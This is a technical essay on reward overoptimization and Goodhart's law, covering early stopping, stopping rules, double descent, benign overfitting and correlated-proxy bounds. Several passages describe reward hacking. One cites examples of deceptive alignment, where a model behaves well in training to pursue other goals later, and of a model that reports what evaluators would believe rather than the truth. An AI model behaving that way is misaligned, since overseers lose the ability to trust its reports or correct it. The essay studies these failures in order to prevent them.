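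No final router ranked first on the held-out examples. On HELM Lite, Pareto feedback revealed the scores of about 13,000 random routers per trial, while scalar feedback revealed almost none. So the 2.0-point gap with scalar feedback on HELM Lite is probably due mostly to ordinary differences between the two sets of examples, and some of the other gaps must be too. The false-winner rates are better evidence of the attack's effect.

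Requiring a clear margin before publishing anything reduced the problem but did not remove it. On HELM Capabilities, a half-point margin still left 67% false winners with Pareto feedback, compared with 8% with scalar feedback. Much larger margins also hid real improvements.

These attacks were deliberate and used far more submissions than a typical developer makes. Allouah and Duchi don't settle how often the problem arises in ordinary development. But their results weaken the explanation that benchmarks have stayed reliable because developers respond only to clear improvements, since doing so offers much less protection when there are many ways to be best.

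### What a fixed proxy reveals

The same reasoning applies to any fixed proxy that a search can query repeatedly. Each answer reveals something about the proxy's errors as well as about true value, and a search can combine many weak clues to find an option that exploits those errors. The number of queries alone is therefore a poor measure of the risk. A thousand exact scores can reveal far more than a thousand replies that are nearly always "no improvement", and a separate score for each criterion can reveal more than an average.

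The defences, however, protect only against estimation error. Differential privacy hides the influence of individual examples, but if a reward model overrates long answers to every prompt, replacing one prompt barely changes the average score, so the noisy scores would still favour long answers. The Ladder would publish the resulting gain as a clear improvement. Less detailed feedback might make an optimiser slower to find such an error, but none of these theorems guarantees that it will. Reinforcement learning against a reward model usually lacks even this delay, because the training algorithm receives a score for every response.

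## What regularization and early stopping can and cannot do

Regularization, such as a penalty on large parameters, and early stopping both keep an optimizer from reaching its best possible score. In least-squares regression, they do nearly the same thing, fitting the strong patterns in the data and mostly ignoring the weak ones. This helps with a flawed proxy only if the proxy's errors are among the weak patterns.

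### Early stopping as a ridge penalty

Least squares finds the coefficients $\beta$ that minimize the average squared difference between the predictions $X\beta$ and the labels $y$ on $n$ examples. The eigenvectors of $X^{T}X/n$ are perpendicular directions, each a combination of features. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ of a direction is the average squared size of the data along it, and a direction is strong if its $\lambda$ is large.

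Suppose gradient descent starts from $\beta = 0$ with step size $\eta$. In a direction where the least-squares coefficient is $b$, each step removes a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of the remaining distance to $b$. Ridge regression instead adds a penalty $\alpha\|\beta\|^2$ to the average squared error. The resulting coefficients are

$$\text{after } t \text{ steps: } \left[1-(1-\eta\lambda)^t\right]b, \qquad \text{ridge: } \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha}\,b.$$

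The table shows the fraction of $b$ that each method fits when $\eta = 0.1$, $t = 50$ and $\alpha = 1/(\eta t) = 0.2$.

| Eigenvalue | Early stopping | Ridge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.5% | 83% |
| 0.3 | 78% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 33% |
| 0.03 | 14% | 13% |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 4.8% |

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, proved that with very small steps and this matching of $\alpha$ to training time, the expected squared error of the early-stopped coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge, whatever the features. They also showed that early stopping is exactly a ridge penalty whose strength varies by direction, equal to $\lambda/[(1-\eta\lambda)^{-t}-1]$. In the example, the penalty strength is 0.195 for the weakest direction and 0.005 for the strongest. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*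 (2024) proves a similar equivalence for any schedule of step sizes.

Regularization and early stopping help when the signal lies in strong directions and the noise in weak ones. The noise in the coefficients always follows this pattern, because label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ gives the least-squares coefficient in a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ an error of variance $\sigma^2/(n\lambda)$. That the signal lies in strong directions is an assumption about the world. Take two directions with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and let $\sigma^2/n = 0.01$. Training to convergence gives an expected squared error of 1.01, nearly all of it from the weak direction. If the true coefficients are 1 in the strong direction and 0 in the weak one, stopping after 50 steps cuts the error to 0.01. If they are 0 and 3, stopping then raises the error to 8.2, because all the signal is in the weak direction, which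 gradient descent has barely begun to fit.

### What the assumption means for a proxy

An optimizer can raise a proxy score by increasing either the true value or the proxy error. Early stopping helps if the true value is easier to increase, because most of the real improvement then comes before most of the exploitation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes this as the usual order for language models. Early in training, high proxy reward goes with real quality, but later it depends mostly on superficial features.

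Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analysed a case where the order of learning can be calculated. A small "teacher" network learns from true labels, and a very large "student" network then learns only from the teacher's predictions, using them as a proxy for the labels. If the student trains to the end, it reproduces the teacher, including its mistakes. But when the target is a single smooth pattern that the teacher can represent, the student learns it faster than it learns most of the teacher's errors. If training stops at the right time, the student's error is on the order of the square of the teacher's. For example, if the teacher's error is 1% of the target's variance, the student's could fall to around 0.01%, but no lower at any stopping time. The formulas rest on a Gaussian approximation that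 closely matches the simulations.

The student gains nothing if the teacher is too small to represent the target. If the target is made of several patterns, each may need its own stopping time. By the time the student has learned the slowest pattern, it may also have copied errors that stopping earlier would have avoided.

The assumption fails when the error is as easy to exploit as the valid part. In Wahi's five-output model, one of the two proxies overrates the reference policy's most common output, so the true reward falls from the start and the best stopping time is zero. A reward model that overrates length may be a milder case, since writing more is one of the easier changes a policy can make.

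*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways the true reward can change as $n$ grows in best-of-n. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper states as a theorem that any bounded true reward has at most one turning point as $n$ grows, but this needs a further condition. Suppose responses are worth 0 in the bottom half of the proxy's ranking and between the 95th and 99.99th percentiles, and all others are worth 1. The average true reward then rises to 0.75 at $n = 4$, falls to 0.02 at $n = 100$ and is back up to 0.63 by $n = 10{,}000$. The theorem does hold if the true reward has at most one turning point along the proxy's ranking. Without that condition, a developer who stops increasing $n$ at the first decline may miss a later recovery.

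### Why the true reward turns

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall geometrically, for environments with finitely many states and actions. They describe a policy $\pi$ by how often it takes each action $a$ in each state $s$, counting later steps less by a discount factor $\gamma$:

$$d_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

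The policy's expected total reward is then the dot product $d_\pi \cdot R$, where $R$ lists the reward for each state and action. The frequencies that policies can achieve form a convex polytope, which is a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Each of its corners corresponds to a policy with no randomness.

An optimizer that climbs the proxy reward $R_1$ as steeply as possible starts by moving straight in the direction of $R_1$. If the angle between $R_1$ and the true reward $R_0$ is less than 90 degrees, both rewards rise. When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it turns and continues along the face. If the new direction is more than 90 degrees from $R_0$, the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. The path may meet many faces, and each turn reduces the proxy reward gained per unit of distance, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimization continues.

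The earlier example of a designer who wants $x + y$ to be large but measures only $x$ works the same way, except that the boundary is circular instead of made of flat faces. The path starts at $x = 0$, $y = 1$ and runs straight to the best point, $x = y = 1$, raising the total from 1 to 2. There it meets the boundary, and the total falls as the path follows it.

To measure how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues sampled grid worlds, trees and random environments with random true rewards. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with another random reward, then optimized it with steadily weaker regularization. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Drops were larger for proxies further from the true reward and for agents that gave more weight to the distant future, while the number of states made little difference. The 19.3% figure depends on how they generated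 the proxies, so it isn't an estimate for proxies that people design.

### A stopping rule and its price

The same geometry gives a stopping rule for a designer who knows that the true reward lies within some angle $\theta$ of the proxy. A step at angle $\varphi$ to the proxy reward raises the proxy by $\|R_1\|\cos\varphi$ per unit of distance. The step's angle to the true reward is at most $\varphi + \theta$, so the step can't lower the true reward as long as $\varphi + \theta \le 90^\circ$, or equivalently $\cos\varphi \ge \sin\theta$. The designer should therefore stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

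$$\frac{d_{\pi_{i+1}}\cdot R_1 - d_{\pi_i}\cdot R_1}{\|d_{\pi_{i+1}}-d_{\pi_i}\|} < \|R_1\|\sin\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ and $\|R_1\|$ exclude any part of a reward that the policy cannot affect. If the gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking, as it does under steepest ascent, then of the policies on the path, the rule picks the one with the best worst case over all true rewards within the angle $\theta$.

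In the two-variable example, the angle between $x$ and $x+y$ is 45 degrees. On the boundary, the gain in $x$ per unit of distance drops below $\sin 45^\circ \approx 0.71$ just after the point $x = y = 1$, so the rule stops at the best point. A designer who believed the angle was at most 30 degrees would continue to $x = 1.22$, where $x+y$ has fallen from 2 to 1.93. If the true objective had been $x$ alone, the 45-degree rule would have stopped 29% below the maximum $x$.

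In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the stopping rule prevented every drop in true reward, but it lost 10% to 44% of that reward on average, depending on the environment. In random environments, the mean loss was 10% but the median was only 0.1%. In a grid world with a cliff along one edge, both were above 40%. The rule loses this much because it stops as soon as *any* reward within the angle would fall, while most of the others would still be rising.

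Karwowski and colleagues also fitted a line to the cases where the true reward would have fallen without early stopping. On that line, stopping gave up as much reward as it saved when the drop was about 21% of the range between the worst and best policies, though individual cases varied widely. For smaller drops, stopping tended to give up more reward than it saved. They recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

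The guarantee depends on $\theta$. If the designer sets it too low, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating $\theta$ from the amount of data used to learn a reward, or from expert judgements of the true reward. The rule also needs the frequencies $d_\pi$. For a language model, estimating these would take a lot of computation, and the estimates would be imprecise.

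### Where the stopping point comes from

In ordinary machine learning, developers stop training when the score on a validation set gets worse. Schmidt (2025) gives the justification in *Testing for Overfitting*. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the model was chosen without the validation data, the average score on $m$ validation examples differs from the expected score by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 m}$. With 1,000 examples, measured accuracy is therefore within 5 percentage points of true accuracy at least 98% of the time. Schmidt warns that tuning a model's settings on the validation set invalidates this guarantee.

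Early stopping works because the validation labels measure the true objective, or something close to it. Scores from a frozen reward model don't, so a developer who watched only those scores would see no reason to stop.

Recent stopping rules for reward optimization therefore use scores from a source other than the reward being optimized. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for companies that run many training jobs on shared hardware. The rule ends a job after a separate evaluation score falls twice in a row, and keeps the best earlier version of the model. The researchers tested it in a simulation where 60% of the reinforcement learning jobs overoptimized.

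| Rule | Stopped jobs that were overoptimizing | Overoptimizing jobs caught | Healthy jobs stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two falls in evaluation score | 98% | 99% | 1.5% |
| Fixed point in training | 57% | 100% | 65% |
| Training loss levels off | 57% | 38% | 25% |

With much noisier evaluations, the first rule caught only 70% of overoptimizing jobs, and 81% of its stops were correct. All the training curves were artificial, and the evaluation score was designed to measure true quality. The simulation therefore supports using such scores when they exist, but it doesn't test whether real evaluations measure quality well enough.

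For best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm called HedgeTune, which calculates the best $n$ from a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. They suggest getting the true scores, which the developer needs only once, from a stronger but more expensive reward model. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning models, instead tracks the correlation between proxy and true rewards over a moving window. A fall towards zero is a sign of overoptimization, but detecting it requires a continuous supply of true scores.

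Even a few true scores can be very useful if the developer uses them only to decide when to stop. Suppose a training run saves 20 versions of a policy without consulting the true scores, and people then rate each version's answers to the same 100 prompts as acceptable or not. By the bound for a fixed list of rules, the top-rated version's score overstates its true acceptance rate by at most 12 percentage points on average, or 4 with 1,000 prompts. This protection weakens if the developer reuses the prompts adaptively, for example by changing the reward model in response to the ratings.

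Developers can also use true scores to improve the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure that optimizes until their stopping rule is met, obtains a more accurate reward with a smaller angle $\theta$, and continues. They prove that it reaches the best policy if $\theta$ eventually shrinks to zero. In practice, the improvement may stop sooner. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports simulations of developers retraining the reward model between rounds of optimization. Overoptimization decreased over successive rounds, but the gains began to level off after three. Restarting from the original policy in each round was the most robust approach, although it limited how far optimization could go.

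Without any true scores, the stopping point has to come from an assumption, such as a bound on the angle or the error scale used to set a KL budget. Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' Law doesn't provide a stopping point, because it proves that a useful limited amount of optimization exists but doesn't specify the amount.

### When the simplest generalization is bad

Leo Gao argued that regularization probably helps a lot but can't fully solve Goodhart's law. Regularization fails if the simplest generalization of the training data is a bad one, or if the data themselves are flawed. One of Gao's examples is a model that learns to report what a human observer would believe instead of what is true. Another is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue different goals later.

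Least squares can illustrate the objection. Suppose a reward model has one feature for an answer's quality and another for flattery. The two always rise and fall together in the training data, but the flattery feature varies over twice the range. Even if the labels record quality perfectly, gradient descent from zero and ridge regression both give flattery 80% of the influence on the score. A stronger penalty or an earlier stop shrinks both contributions in proportion, so flattery's share stays at 80%. More data of the same kind doesn't change it either.

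Early stopping interferes with the natural remedy, which is to add examples that separate the two features. If quality and flattery are independent in 1% of examples, the direction that distinguishes them has an eigenvalue of only about 0.016. After 50 steps of size 0.1, flattery still accounts for about 74% of the score, and removing 99% of the mistake takes about 2,900 steps. Stopping early keeps the model from learning much from the rare examples, just as it keeps the model from fitting noise. A developer would do better to collect many such examples, or to give them extra weight, than to rely on a few.

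The objection is weaker against a KL penalty, which discourages departures from the reference policy whether or not they are simple. Adopting a simple behaviour still incurs a large penalty if the behaviour is very rare under the reference policy. Flattery probably isn't that rare, so a KL penalty would do less to prevent it.

The simplest generalization can also be a good one. If quality had varied on a larger scale than flattery in the example, the same training would have favoured quality, and regularization would have helped to keep flattery out. The outcome depends on the features a model already has, and Gao's argument doesn't establish how often the simplest generalization is a bad one.

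True scores could settle this for a particular model, but they are hardest to get for the kind of failure Gao describes. If a model reports what its evaluators would believe, they give it top scores throughout training, so a stopping rule based on those scores would never end the training.

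## Models that fit their data perfectly and still predict well

Very large models often fit noisy training data exactly and still predict new data well. In these cases, training has pushed the proxy to its limit without the true objective collapsing, which seems to contradict the strong version of Goodhart's law. But perfect fits are harmless only under certain conditions, which usually don't hold when a policy is trained against a reward model, so more optimization can still hurt there.

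### Double descent

In the textbook account, a larger model first predicts better, because it captures more of the real pattern, and then worse, because it starts to fit noise. But in 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found that test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit every training example, and then falls again as the model grows. This pattern is known as double descent, and the forum post *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* (2019) recounts their finding.

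In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in modern image classifiers trained on noisy labels and in translation models. They also found it over the course of training, where a single model's test error fell, rose and fell again. More data could make a model worse, and in one case four and a half times as much data increased the test loss. Fitting a larger sample takes a larger model, so extra data can move a model that was well past the threshold back to it.

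Sohl-Dickstein's toy figure shows this pattern. Only one 10-parameter curve passes through all ten points, and it swings wildly. Countless 10,000-parameter curves also pass through them, and training produces a smooth one.

### The minimum-norm example

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent back about three decades before Belkin's paper and shows that it also occurs in linear models, where it is possible to calculate the error exactly. Kasy (2026), in *Double descent in linear models*, considers $n$ examples with $d$ independent, normally distributed features of variance 1, true coefficients $\beta^*$ and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If $d > n$, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and Kasy takes the one with the smallest sum of squares, the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent from zero reaches the same one. The expected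 squared error on new data, beyond the unavoidable $\sigma^2$, is

$$\sigma^2\frac{d}{n-d-1}\ \ (d<n-1), \qquad \sigma^2\frac{n}{d-n-1}+\|\beta^*\|^2\,\frac{d-n}{d}\ \ (d>n+1).$$

The terms in $\sigma^2$ are the variance, which comes from fitting noise. The last term is the squared bias, which comes from learning only part of the true coefficients. The table uses Kasy's values of $n = 100$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\|\beta^*\|^2 = 4$.

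| Parameters | Variance | Squared bias | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 95 | 23.75 | 0 | 23.75 |
| 105 | 25.00 | 0.19 | 25.19 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 2.00 | 3.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 3.60 | 3.71 |

Near the threshold, the training data hardly vary in some directions, so fitting the noise in those directions requires huge coefficients. With 1,000 parameters, small coefficients are enough, but the model still predicts poorly. Always predicting zero would give an error of 4, so the 1,000-parameter model has learned very little, and the 50-parameter model does much better. Kasy notes that additional features often carry new information, a benefit of larger models that the formula leaves out.

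The formula also reproduces the rise in error that extra data can cause. With 95 parameters, the error is 3.03 for 50 examples, 23.75 for 100 and 0.11 for 1,000. According to Kasy, the peak disappears if the developer tunes a ridge penalty or stops training when the test loss rises.

Recht (2025), in *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, criticizes the usual explanation of overfitting as a tradeoff between bias and variance. Recht argues that squared error always splits into these terms, but that nothing requires one to rise when the other falls. The table supports this, since going from 50 to 95 parameters multiplies the variance by 23 without reducing the bias. Going from 200 to 1,000 lowers the variance and raises the bias, the opposite of what the textbook account predicts for a larger model.

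### When memorized noise does little harm

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm solution can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as the best linear rule. This is benign overfitting, and it depends on the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ of the features' covariance. Leaving out the $k$ strongest directions, they define two effective counts of the rest:

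$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

If the remaining eigenvalues are all equal, both counts are simply the number of remaining directions. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k \ge bn$, where $b$ is a constant. With features scaled so that $\lambda_1 = 1$, overfitting is benign if, as $n$ grows,

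$$\frac{r_0}{n}\to 0, \qquad \frac{k^*}{n}\to 0, \qquad \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\to 0.$$

In words, the total variance of the features must be small compared with the sample size, there must be few strong directions, and there must be far more weak directions than examples, with no handful of them accounting for most of their combined variance. Fitting the noise then adds $\sigma^2(k^*/n + n/R_{k^*})$ to the prediction error, up to a constant factor.

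Suppose there are 100 examples, 5 directions with eigenvalue 1 that determine the true value, and 10,000 irrelevant directions with eigenvalue 0.001. The three ratios are then 0.15, 0.05 and 0.01. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) shows that the weak directions together act as a ridge penalty on the strong ones, here with a strength of $10{,}000 \times 0.001/100 = 0.1$. The model therefore learns about 91% of each true coefficient and uses the weak directions to fit the rest of the training labels exactly. The weak directions reproduce nearly all of the label noise on the training examples, but on a fresh example they add a random error with a standard deviation of only about $0.1\sigma$.

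Bartlett and colleagues show that if the covariance stays fixed as the sample grows, overfitting is benign for only a narrow range of eigenvalue patterns. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, argue that real tasks have a fixed dimension and that overfitting in most networks is neither benign nor catastrophic but somewhere in between.

| Type | Error on new data as the sample grows | Examples |
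| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | Approaches the lowest possible | Networks stopped early |
| Tempered | Levels off above the lowest possible, but better than chance | Networks trained to a perfect fit; copying the label of the nearest example |
| Catastrophic | Grows without limit, or approaches chance in classification | Models at the double-descent peak |

Researchers trained image classifiers to a perfect fit on photographs of animals and vehicles after flipping some of the labels. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and it did not fall to zero as the training set grew. Even in ordinary supervised learning, fitting all of the noise usually makes predictions worse.

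### Which perfect fit training picks

Models that fit every training example have the same training accuracy, so it can't explain why some predict better than others. Belkin and colleagues suggested that a larger class of models contains simpler perfect fits and that training tends to find them. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that, although theorems connect the capacity of a class to good predictions, none does so for the simplicity of an individual model. Calling the chosen fit "simple" therefore makes it easy to overlook the assumption that this kind of fit suits the problem.

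The online notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) recommends Peter Bartlett's survey for the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. The survey covers benign overfitting and implicit bias, an algorithm's built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others. Bartlett's abstract for a lecture with nearly the same title, in *Modern machine learning methods* (2026), describes progress on which solutions gradient methods favour and when those solutions can overfit and still predict well.

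Whether overfitting is benign can depend on which measure of coefficient size the solution minimizes. Barzilai and Shamir prove that benign overfitting extends to many such measures, including one that the optimizer Adam tends to keep small in some settings. Benign overfitting can fail for the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, whose excess error can grow with the logarithm of the sample size. Boosting, which repeatedly adjusts the coefficient of the feature most correlated with the remaining error, leads to this solution. *When Does ℓ2-Boosting Overfit Benignly?* (Su, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that with normally distributed features, boosting concentrates the noise in a few of them instead of spreading it out. With 1,000 times as many features as examples, the noise then adds error on the order of $0.14\sigma^2$ instead of $0.001\sigma^2$.

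Whether a model that fits its data perfectly also predicts well depends on the data as much as the algorithm. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with an idealized version of Muon, another optimizer. Each training example had its own irrelevant feature that a model could use to memorize that example's label. Both optimizers fit all the corrupted labels after one step. When the irrelevant features lay along a common direction, the Muon-like method predicted almost perfectly, while gradient descent did little better than chance. When the features pointed in many directions, gradient descent did much better. Braun and colleagues also prove that the Muon-like method can predict well after one step and substantially worse after further training, even though it fits every label throughout.

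A model that fits its training data perfectly can also predict worse than one that fits it badly. In a model from *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026), one strong feature determines the label, with no noise, and many weak features are irrelevant. Suppose the strong feature has a variance of 100, there are 1,000 weak features of variance 1, and a learner takes one gradient step on a single example whose label is 1. A step that fits the example exactly gives a test error of 0.83, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The step with the lowest test error, 0.09, leaves the learner predicting 10 for the training example instead of 1.

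### Adversarial inputs

Overfitting is called benign when a model's average error on new examples from the training distribution stays low. Hao and Zhang (2024) found in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* that benign overfitting can still make models more vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to cause errors.

The example with 10,000 weak directions shows how this can happen. Each coefficient that stores noise is tiny, but together they form a vector of length about $3.2\sigma$. A random input is nearly perpendicular to this vector, so the coefficients barely affect its prediction. But an adversary can move an input directly along the vector. A move of length 1, about a third of the typical length of an input's weak features, changes the prediction by $3.2\sigma$, about 32 times the typical random error, without changing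 the true value.

Ranade and Sahai later found a similar gap in their noise-free model, where reaching low error on random inputs can take far fewer examples than reaching low sensitivity to an adversary. In an earlier, more encouraging result, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021, *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*) proved that a linear classifier trained on adversarial inputs can fit noisy labels and still come close to the lowest possible error on both ordinary and moderately altered inputs. Developers can therefore avoid the harm, but only by training against the alterations themselves.

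### Capacity of the proxy and pressure from the policy

Double descent concerns the capacity of the reward model, which learns the proxy. The inference that more optimization need not hurt confuses this capacity with how hard a policy optimizes the finished proxy, for example through a larger $n$ in best-of-n or more nats of KL divergence. A larger reward model may well be a better proxy, but this doesn't show that it is safe to optimize a given proxy harder.

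Past the interpolation threshold, a model already fits every training label, so making it larger can't raise its training score. The larger model predicts new data better because training can select from a larger set of perfect fits. A policy's reward usually has no such ceiling, since there is nearly always a response with a slightly higher reward. As optimization pressure increases, fewer policies score well enough, which leaves less room to choose a mild one.

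Pass-or-fail rewards are an exception. Suppose 10% of the reference policy's responses pass a set of tests. Many policies pass every time, and the one closest to the reference policy draws only from the reference policy's passing responses, at a KL divergence of $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ nats. If 1 in 1,000 of those passing responses exploits a flaw in the tests, the new policy exploits it at the same rate. Best-of-n with random tie-breaking approaches this policy as $n$ grows, so drawing more responses eventually makes almost no difference. But a policy that exploits the flaw every time also gets a perfect score, and without a KL penalty, the reinforcement learning objective doesn't favor one policy over the other.

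The other condition, that test points come from the training distribution, fails because optimization is meant to change which responses the reward model scores. Using only the responses in its training data would not help. *Interpolation in Statistical Learning* points out that at the training inputs, every perfect fit has an expected squared error of $2\sigma^2$ on new labels, half of it from memorized noise. If a reward model has memorized noisy ratings, choosing the highest-scoring of the rated responses selects for that noise, just as best-of-n does.

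Limiting the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy can restore much of the protection. Suppose the reward model is the one with 10,000 weak directions, and the reference policy's responses have the same normally distributed features as the reward model's training data. Shifting every response by a length of 1 in the worst direction would require a KL divergence of about 500 nats. With a limit of 10 nats, memorized noise can raise the policy's average score by at most about $0.45\sigma$. This bound applies only to random noise in the labels. A reward model that overfits benignly will still reproduce any consistent bias in the ratings, such as a preference for long answers.

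## Why a proxy that is accurate on average can fail when optimized

Developers usually test a reward model on responses from the reference policy. Optimization makes other responses common, so even if the reward model is accurate on the test, developers may learn little about how it will behave once a policy is optimized against it.

### How optimization selects errors

Let $w(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ be the number of times more probable a response $y$ is under the new policy than under the reference policy. The average proxy error then changes by

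$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\xi]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\xi] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[(w-1)\,\xi\right],$$

which is the covariance of $w$ and the error under the reference policy. Optimization raises $w$ where the proxy score is high. Since a positive error is one reason for a high score, the covariance is usually positive.

Suppose a reward model correctly scores 999 in 1,000 of the reference policy's responses but gives its top score to the remaining one, which is worthless. A large test would correctly put its accuracy at 99.9%. Best-of-n returns the worthless response whenever it is among the draws, which happens 1.6% of the time for n = 16, 9.5% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 1,000.

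The reward model in this example need not have any generalization gap. The problem is an unusually adversarial change of distribution, because training a policy on a proxy moves the policy towards the proxy's mistakes, at least those that raise the score. A classifier trained on one hospital's scans may also do worse at another hospital, but the new scans aren't selected for the classifier's mistakes.

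The same thing happens when developers train an agent inside a learned simulator. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still get one crucial transition wrong, and an agent can learn to visit that transition repeatedly. They propose training the simulator against the policy whose simulated value differs most from its real value. Finding that policy is a reinforcement learning problem, with the simulator's error as the reward. In their control experiments, this method reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

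Shang and colleagues proved that rare errors do little harm over a short period of training. But their theorem requires the affected responses to be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts, so the rarity of errors gives less assurance as optimization continues.

### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a bound on how much damage the change of distribution can do. Let $G$ be a response's true value and $M$ its proxy score, both rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Suppose their correlation there is $r > 0$. The distance between the policies is the chi-squared divergence,

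$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[(w-1)^2\right].$$

Now take $D = M - rG$. Under the reference policy it has mean 0 and variance $1 + r^2 - 2r^2 = 1-r^2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality therefore gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[M]-r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[(w-1)D\right] \le \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2},$$

and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] \ge \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[M]-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

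The left-hand side is the gain in true value over the reference policy, in standard deviations. The designer can calculate everything on the right-hand side except $r$, and needs some true scores to estimate it.

For best-of-n, the density of the chosen response's rank $u$ is $nu^{n-1}$, so if ties are negligible

$$\chi^2 = \int_0^1 n^2u^{2n-2}\,du - 1 = \frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}.$$

In the table, $r = 0.9$ and proxy scores are normally distributed. The last column is for the case where true values and proxy scores are also jointly normal, which makes the true gain exactly 0.9 times the proxy gain.

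| n | Proxy gain | $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if jointly normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 1.49 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 1.34 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.17 | 0.66 | 1.59 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.70 | 0.41 | 1.86 |
| 57 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.00 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.06 | −0.61 | 2.26 |

The guarantee is strongest at about n = 9 and disappears a little below n = 60. The proxy gain grows roughly like $\sqrt{\log n}$, while the amount subtracted from it grows like $\sqrt n$. If the correlation is 0.5, the guarantee disappears after n = 5. If it is 0.99, the guarantee lasts until n is a little over 1,000.

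Losing the guarantee doesn't mean that the policy has got worse. In the jointly normal case, the true value keeps rising for every n. But the correlation alone can't rule out a decline. Suppose the true value is

$$G = 1.067\,M + 0.067 - 6.65\,u^{99}.$$

True value rises with the proxy up to about the 96th percentile of the reference policy's responses, then falls, and drops below average just past the 99th, yet its correlation with the proxy is still 0.9. Best-of-16 gains 1.03 standard deviations of true value, but best-of-100 loses 0.60, nearly all of the 0.61 that the bound allows. A designer who knows only the correlation can't tell this case from the harmless one.

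A chi-squared budget requires only finite variances, whereas a KL budget requires light-tailed errors. The same inequality, applied to a proxy error with standard deviation $\sigma$, caps the gain from error at $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$. In the earlier example of a proxy that overrates a one-in-a-million response by 100 points, $\sigma$ is 0.1, and a policy that gives this response 10% of the time has a chi-squared divergence of about 10,000. The cap is therefore 10 points, which is exactly what the policy gains.

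But the designer still has to know $\sigma$ or $r$, and a test sample that doesn't include the rare error would give an estimated correlation of 1.

### Regularization in practice

The bound suggests maximizing the proxy minus a penalty on $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with a weaker penalty when the proxy correlates better with the true reward. This keeps the policy from doing worse than the reference, but it may not allow any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation below 1, there is a problem in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, but the bound doesn't guarantee a gain for any policy.

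They tested such penalties in several simulated environments. In the traffic simulator, the true objective is to minimize total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Higher average speed is correlated with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving. An agent that optimized speed without restraint blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

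In tasks with many steps, slightly different choices at each step can lead to very different situations. The table therefore compares penalizing changes in the policy's actions with penalizing changes in its *occupancy*, which is how often it visits each situation, or how often it takes each action in each situation. Higher true reward is better.

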